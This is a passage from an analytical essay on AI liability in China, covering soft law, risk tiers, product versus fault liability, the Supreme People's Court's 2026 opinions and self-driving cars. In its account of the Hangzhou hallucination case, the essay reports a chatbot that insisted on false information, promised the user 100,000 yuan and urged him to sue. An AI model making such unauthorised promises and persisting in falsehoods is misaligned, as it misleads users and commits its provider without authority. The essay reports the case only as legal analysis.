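Soft law needs review before it becomes binding. In July 2023, sixteen carmakers, including BYD and Tesla, signed a fair-competition pledge that ruled out "abnormal" prices. The industry association later withdrew the clause because it conflicted with the spirit of China's Anti-Monopoly Law. Zeng and colleagues therefore want associations, AI companies and standards bodies to file their rules with regulators, who would amend or cancel unlawful ones. They are equally wary that regulators might issue "soft" rules to avoid the normal lawmaking procedure.

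Converting soft rules into binding duties helps an injured person more than the other remedies, because breach of a binding duty is usually easier to prove than a general failure to take care. The article also mentions a shorter route, in which a court recognises a soft rule as binding in a particular case. This is hard to reconcile with the article's later statement that courts cannot base their decisions on soft law.

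Hard law doesn't guarantee results either, as labelling has shown. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* notes that platforms still have no binding, measurable standard for how much AI content they must detect, so a regulator who finds a video that a platform missed cannot easily tell whether the platform is missing too many.

### Prevention without compensation

None of these remedies obliges anyone to pay an injured person. This is a serious limit if one reads the article as a theory of liability, though its authors never claimed it was one. They cite a warning that soft-law theory risks ruling out judicial remedies in advance, but their own list includes no compensation fund, compulsory insurance or new right to sue. The tools mostly produce evidence, in the form of reports, declarations and audit records. Such evidence matters a great deal when the model is opaque, but it helps only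 someone who can obtain it and has a legal claim to use it in.

Leniency is the riskiest proposal because it can weaken deterrence if the regulator rewards paperwork instead of safeguards. To use invented figures, suppose a company without a certain safeguard has a 20% chance of a 10 million yuan fine, an expected cost of 2 million. The safeguard removes that risk and costs 1.5 million, so the company buys it. But if the regulator halves fines for any company with a compliance certificate, which costs 100,000 yuan, the company can skip the safeguard and expect to pay only 1.1 million for the certificate and fines.

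The result changes if the company can get the reduction only by installing the safeguard and showing that it works. Leniency might also encourage companies to report problems that a regulator would otherwise miss. Either way, the reduction should apply only to penalties owed to the state, not to the victim's compensation. Zeng and colleagues write about penalties, so their proposal is compatible with this limit, but they do not state it.

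Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Renmin University, go further toward helping victims. In *Challenges and Responses of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, they propose requiring AI providers to preserve prompts, outputs and generation logs and disclose them in a dispute. If a provider refused to hand over necessary information, the law could presume it was at fault. They would also let people challenge a wrong "AI-generated" label and claim compensation if the party that applied it was at fault, which would give the livestreaming artists a remedy.

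The teacher falsely described as a criminal would benefit from the duty to disclose. A log could show whether the chatbot invented the accusation or a user supplied it, and the provider could no longer gain by withholding that log. The proposal would not settle every case, because a complete log may record what the model wrote without showing whether a careful company would have prevented it.

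## Fault or product liability in China's draft laws and courts

Liang Zheng has said very little about which legal rule should apply to claims over harm from AI. When he called for "product responsibility" in July 2026, he did not make clear whether he meant product liability in the legal sense. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about how to compensate victims or when China should pass a general AI law. On self-driving accidents, he said only that the system and the vehicle are mainly responsible at Level 4.

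Liang's 2022 article with Zeng and Zhang, *欧盟人工智能的规制路径及其对我国的启示* ("The EU's approach to regulating AI and its lessons for China"), concerns the AI Act, which regulates what companies do before anyone is hurt and leaves damages to other laws. In February 2025, according to Tsinghua's summary of his *China Daily* article, he called for a more adaptive framework. Such a framework could be a statute, a court's case-by-case test or an industry code. Other scholars have had to be more specific, as have the courts since late 2025.

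### Should the rule depend on risk?

Two full expert drafts of an AI law, the scholars' draft and version 2.0 of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law, were circulating by 2024. A Beihang University journal then held a forum on them, published as Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024) ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"). Its editors wrote that most scholars now wanted faster legislation but still disagreed sharply about the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

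A 2024 proposal would apply no-fault liability to high-risk systems, presumed fault to limited-risk systems and ordinary fault to low-risk systems. If the dosage adviser in the hospital example counted as high-risk, the patient would only have to prove that it caused the bleed. Someone who followed a bad restaurant tip from a low-risk chatbot would have to prove carelessness.

This makes compensation easiest to get where injuries are likely to be worst. But it is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which answers questions about both restaurants and blood thinners. If the law puts the chatbot in the low tier, a patient who relied on it for a dose gets the weakest protection, while putting it in the high tier makes its provider liable without fault even for trivial errors. The tier would have to depend on the use, and a judge would often have to decide it after the harm, so companies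 would lose much of the certainty that fixed tiers seem to offer.

Xu Rongling (2025), in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* ("Conflicts and corrections in the attribution of liability in AI tort legislation"), objects to basing tort liability on risk tiers. Xu traces the idea to the EU's risk-based regulation and thinks it confuses administrative law with tort law. Tort rules traditionally vary with the interest that was harmed, whereas risk tiers put the danger of the technology first and leave each party unsure of its liability. Xu would use the public interest to divide the work between regulators and courts, and let new kinds of risk into tort law only through a limited general clause.

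Xu concedes that harm from AI can be severe and costly to investigate, and that those responsible may well escape a lawsuit. Xu sees these as reasons to rely on regulators. Relying on them may be right for preventing accidents, but a fine goes to the state, so a patient whom the regulator failed to protect still needs a workable claim for compensation.

In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Hong Wu (2026) defends fault as the general rule. Wu distinguishes legal risk from mere danger and argues that calling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability. Under a fault rule, a court can examine what each party did and handle many kinds of claim. Wu finds that neither expanding product liability nor treating AI systems as legal persons is a coherent alternative.

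The argument works well where the parties made separate choices, as when a hospital skipped a pharmacist's check. It works less well where everyone took reasonable care, because the patient, who had the least chance to prevent the loss, then bears all of it. Sun, who otherwise warns against heavy rules, accepts strict liability in medicine and driving.

Lawmakers may not want risk tiers. In spring 2025 Zhou Guangquan, vice chair of the Constitution and Law Committee of China's legislature and dean of Tsinghua's law school, told a Beijing forum that a comprehensive AI law was not urgent. He was also reluctant to draw on the EU's risk-based approach, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). The government has since promised to speed up work on a law but has not said it will adopt risk tiers for liability.

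### Can a model's answer be a product?

Product liability applies only if the AI system is legally a product. The article *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024) ("Updating the legislation on AI product liability") argues that a product need not be a physical object and that even the information a model generates may count as a product. Under its proposal, courts would distinguish products from services by type of case. It also recommends that China revise its Product Quality Law while drafting an AI law, so that the rules on safety and liability match.

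A court would judge whether a system was unreasonably dangerous by looking at its instructions, the effect of other products, its ability to learn and its updates. Causation would depend partly on whether the system assists a person or replaces one. If the dosage adviser only suggests a dose, the supplier can argue that the doctor's decision to prescribe it was the real cause. That argument is much weaker if the system controls the infusion pump. The article would also have courts presume causation, which addresses part of the black-box problem, but the patient would still need to show a defect.

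Suppliers could keep some defences in a narrower form. Normally a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that did not exist when it sold the product, but an AI supplier may keep changing its system for years, so the article proposes that courts take updates and self-learning into account. The proposal would also limit the "development risk" defence, which covers defects that science could not detect at the time of sale. For instance, suppliers would have to keep monitoring their systems' performance. According to the article, open-source developers do not need a separate defence.

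### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court had to choose between fault and product liability in a case about AI hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, calls it China's first case on a provider's liability for hallucinations.

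The plaintiff, who shares Liang Zheng's surname, had asked a chatbot about university admissions and was given false information about a campus. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the campus did not exist, while Ivy Liang (2026) of the law firm Gowling WLG describes an incorrect address. The chatbot repeated the claim when he objected. After he produced evidence, it told him he would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

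The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Ivy Liang dates the dismissal to January 2026, but the court had announced on December 29 that the judgment was already in effect.

The court found that the chatbot's promise was not binding. Under Chinese law, only people and organisations can make binding promises, and the provider had not authorised or programmed the chatbot to make one. The court also found that the plaintiff could not reasonably rely on such a statement, because a model's output is so uncertain.

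The court treated the chatbot as a service and applied fault liability. It reasoned that the Interim Measures regulate generative AI "services" and that the system lacked standardised, stable qualities that an inspector could check. The judges added that generating content with AI is generally not a high-risk activity, that developers have limited control over the answers and that strict liability could hold back innovation.

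The wording of the Interim Measures is weak support, because their drafters were setting administrative duties, not classifying software for compensation. The point about stable qualities is better, but it has the awkward result that the more unpredictable a system is, the better its provider's argument against strict liability. It also does not cover every AI system. A hospital might buy the dosage adviser in a fixed version that covers a known list of drugs. An inspector could test that version, so a court could accept the Hangzhou reasoning and still call the adviser a product.

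The court applied fault liability, so it examined the care the provider had taken. A provider must strictly review toxic and illegal content, but it does not have to guarantee that every answer is accurate. It must prominently tell users about the system's limits and give clear warnings when they ask professional questions that affect personal safety or property. It must also use the technical safeguards common in the industry and reach the market's average level of reliability, with higher requirements for healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship.

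The provider met these duties. It had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and had completed the required security filings and assessments. It also gave the court evidence of several layers of safeguards. The plaintiff could not show any harm, because the false information had not affected his later decisions.

The lack of harm would have defeated him under any of the rules. The choice of rule would have mattered only if he had suffered a loss, for example by missing an application deadline:

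| Rule | Likely result on the actual facts | Likely result if the answer had cost him money |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | He loses, as he did | He still loses, because the provider had warned users and taken common precautions |
| Presumed fault | He loses because he suffered no harm | The provider must prove its care. Its evidence would probably be enough, but a provider with poor records could lose |
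| No-fault | He loses because he suffered no harm | He has a good chance if he proves that the answer caused the loss, whatever precautions the provider took |

Under product liability, the user would also have had to show a defect, and one wrong answer from a system that warns it can make mistakes may not be enough. His own doubts would weaken his claim under every rule, because a court might ask why he relied on the chatbot after challenging it and finding evidence against its answer.

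The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers ask what extra safeguards a provider would owe if a hallucination led to mental harm or death, especially among children, older people or the mentally vulnerable. The judgment does not settle this, although such a victim could start from its stricter requirements for companionship and counselling services.

### The top court's default rule

On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court made fault liability the national default in its opinions on AI disputes. Under Article 3, judges apply fault liability unless a statute provides for presumed fault or no-fault liability. Zhao (2026) explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court wanted to avoid excessive liability while the industry is young. Zhao adds that the opinions are judicial policy, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation. They create no new law, but they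 carry considerable authority with judges.

Under Article 3, judges deciding fault are to consider the system itself, its setting, how far the effects could spread, and what precautions developers and providers took. For users, judges are also to consider whether they could foresee and control the harm.

Under the court's general principles, judges should also distinguish general-purpose from specialised models, and open from closed ones, because their risks and their makers' control differ. In the hospital example, this helps the developer of the open model more than the open-source provision does, because the principles apply beyond intellectual property. It also makes the software firm more exposed to liability, because the firm sold a specialised system for a dangerous task.

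Fault liability is only the default, and statutes can make exceptions. In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* ("Liability for incorrect personal information generated by AI"), Zhu Xiaofeng (2026) would presume fault when the defendant is a processor of personal information, and otherwise require the claimant to prove it. Under this rule, the teacher whom a chatbot falsely described as a criminal might not have to prove fault.

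The opinions contain a separate rule for her situation. If a chatbot's output damages someone's reputation or privacy, the victim can notify the provider, giving proof of identity and initial evidence of the infringement. A provider that does not promptly take necessary steps, such as stopping the output, is liable for the resulting harm. A user who deliberately prompts a chatbot to produce the false statement is liable too.

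A notice does little to help a teacher who lost her job before she knew about the statement. Jiang Peishan (2026), in *技术不是"免责牌"* ("Technology is no licence to escape liability"), reports that the court's judicial committee, which reviewed the draft, did not rule out holding providers liable without a notice if they ignored obvious infringement. That liability would rest on a Civil Code article on online services that know, or should know, that a user is breaking the law. Jiang also mentions a case in which a court held a provider liable after its AI invented criminal charges, so the Hangzhou judgment does not protect providers from every claim over a hallucination.

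The opinions give some of the deepfake victims described earlier more direct remedies. They explain how courts should use injunctions to stop violations of personality rights, since an ordinary lawsuit may come too late for someone like Wang Sinuo. According to the People's Court Daily's summary, customers who bought goods because of a fake celebrity endorsement may receive punitive damages if the seller committed fraud.

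### Flexible rules in court

Zeng, Liang and Zhang wanted rules that could change with the technology. The top court's approach fits this well because a list of factors goes out of date more slowly than a list of forbidden uses. The court also left some disputed questions open, including copyright in AI-generated content, until judges have more experience.

The Hangzhou judgment gives soft law a practical effect that the 2024 article did not explain. Because the court measured care partly by common industry practice, a provider that ignores a widely used safeguard now risks paying damages. This partly reconciles the article's conflicting statements about soft law in court, because a judge can use an industry standard as evidence of proper care without treating it as law.

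Relying on the industry's average is risky because a precaution that most companies neglect may never become part of the expected care. The top court's factors partly guard against this by requiring judges to consider what was technically possible as well. But the factors are flexible, so a firm launching a new medical system cannot easily predict how a judge will weigh them.

The 2024 article did not settle how to divide responsibility among the many parties it described. The opinions begin to do so, basing each party's share largely on what it could foresee, prevent and control. But these factors concern fault, so they do not help when parties cause harm despite being careful.

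### Cars

The rules are most specific for cars. The opinions apply the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law to accidents and make the manufacturer or seller liable for harm that a defective vehicle causes. If an accident involving driver assistance results from both a defect and the driver's mistake, the injured person can claim against the driver and the manufacturer or seller together, as Liu Xi (2026) reports in *"临危甩锅"成历史！* for the newspaper National Business Daily. This is compatible with Liang's view that users bear the main responsibility but not all of it.

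Liu describes a familiar dispute in which the assistance system switches off a second before a crash and hands control back to the driver. Usually only the carmaker has the complete record. A court can now require manufacturers, sellers or operators to produce genuine and complete event data, as far as the case requires. Ji Xuehong of North China University of Technology had earlier suggested that the party with more information should bear more of the burden of proof. The court's power to demand data does not go that far, because the injured person may still have to use that data to prove a defect.

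The opinions also address the advertising that Liang criticised in July, letting buyers claim against a carmaker or seller that misled them about a car's level of automation or its performance. But drivers keep their own duties. In a criminal case that the top court published as guidance in February 2026, a person who had switched on driver assistance still counted as the driver.

The draft Road Traffic Safety Law would draw the same line, making the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations only while the self-driving function was on. The rules for ordinary vehicles would apply at other times, and would always apply to cars that have only driver assistance. A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car could use a recorded violation as evidence, but would still need to show that the car was defective to win a product liability claim against the manufacturer.
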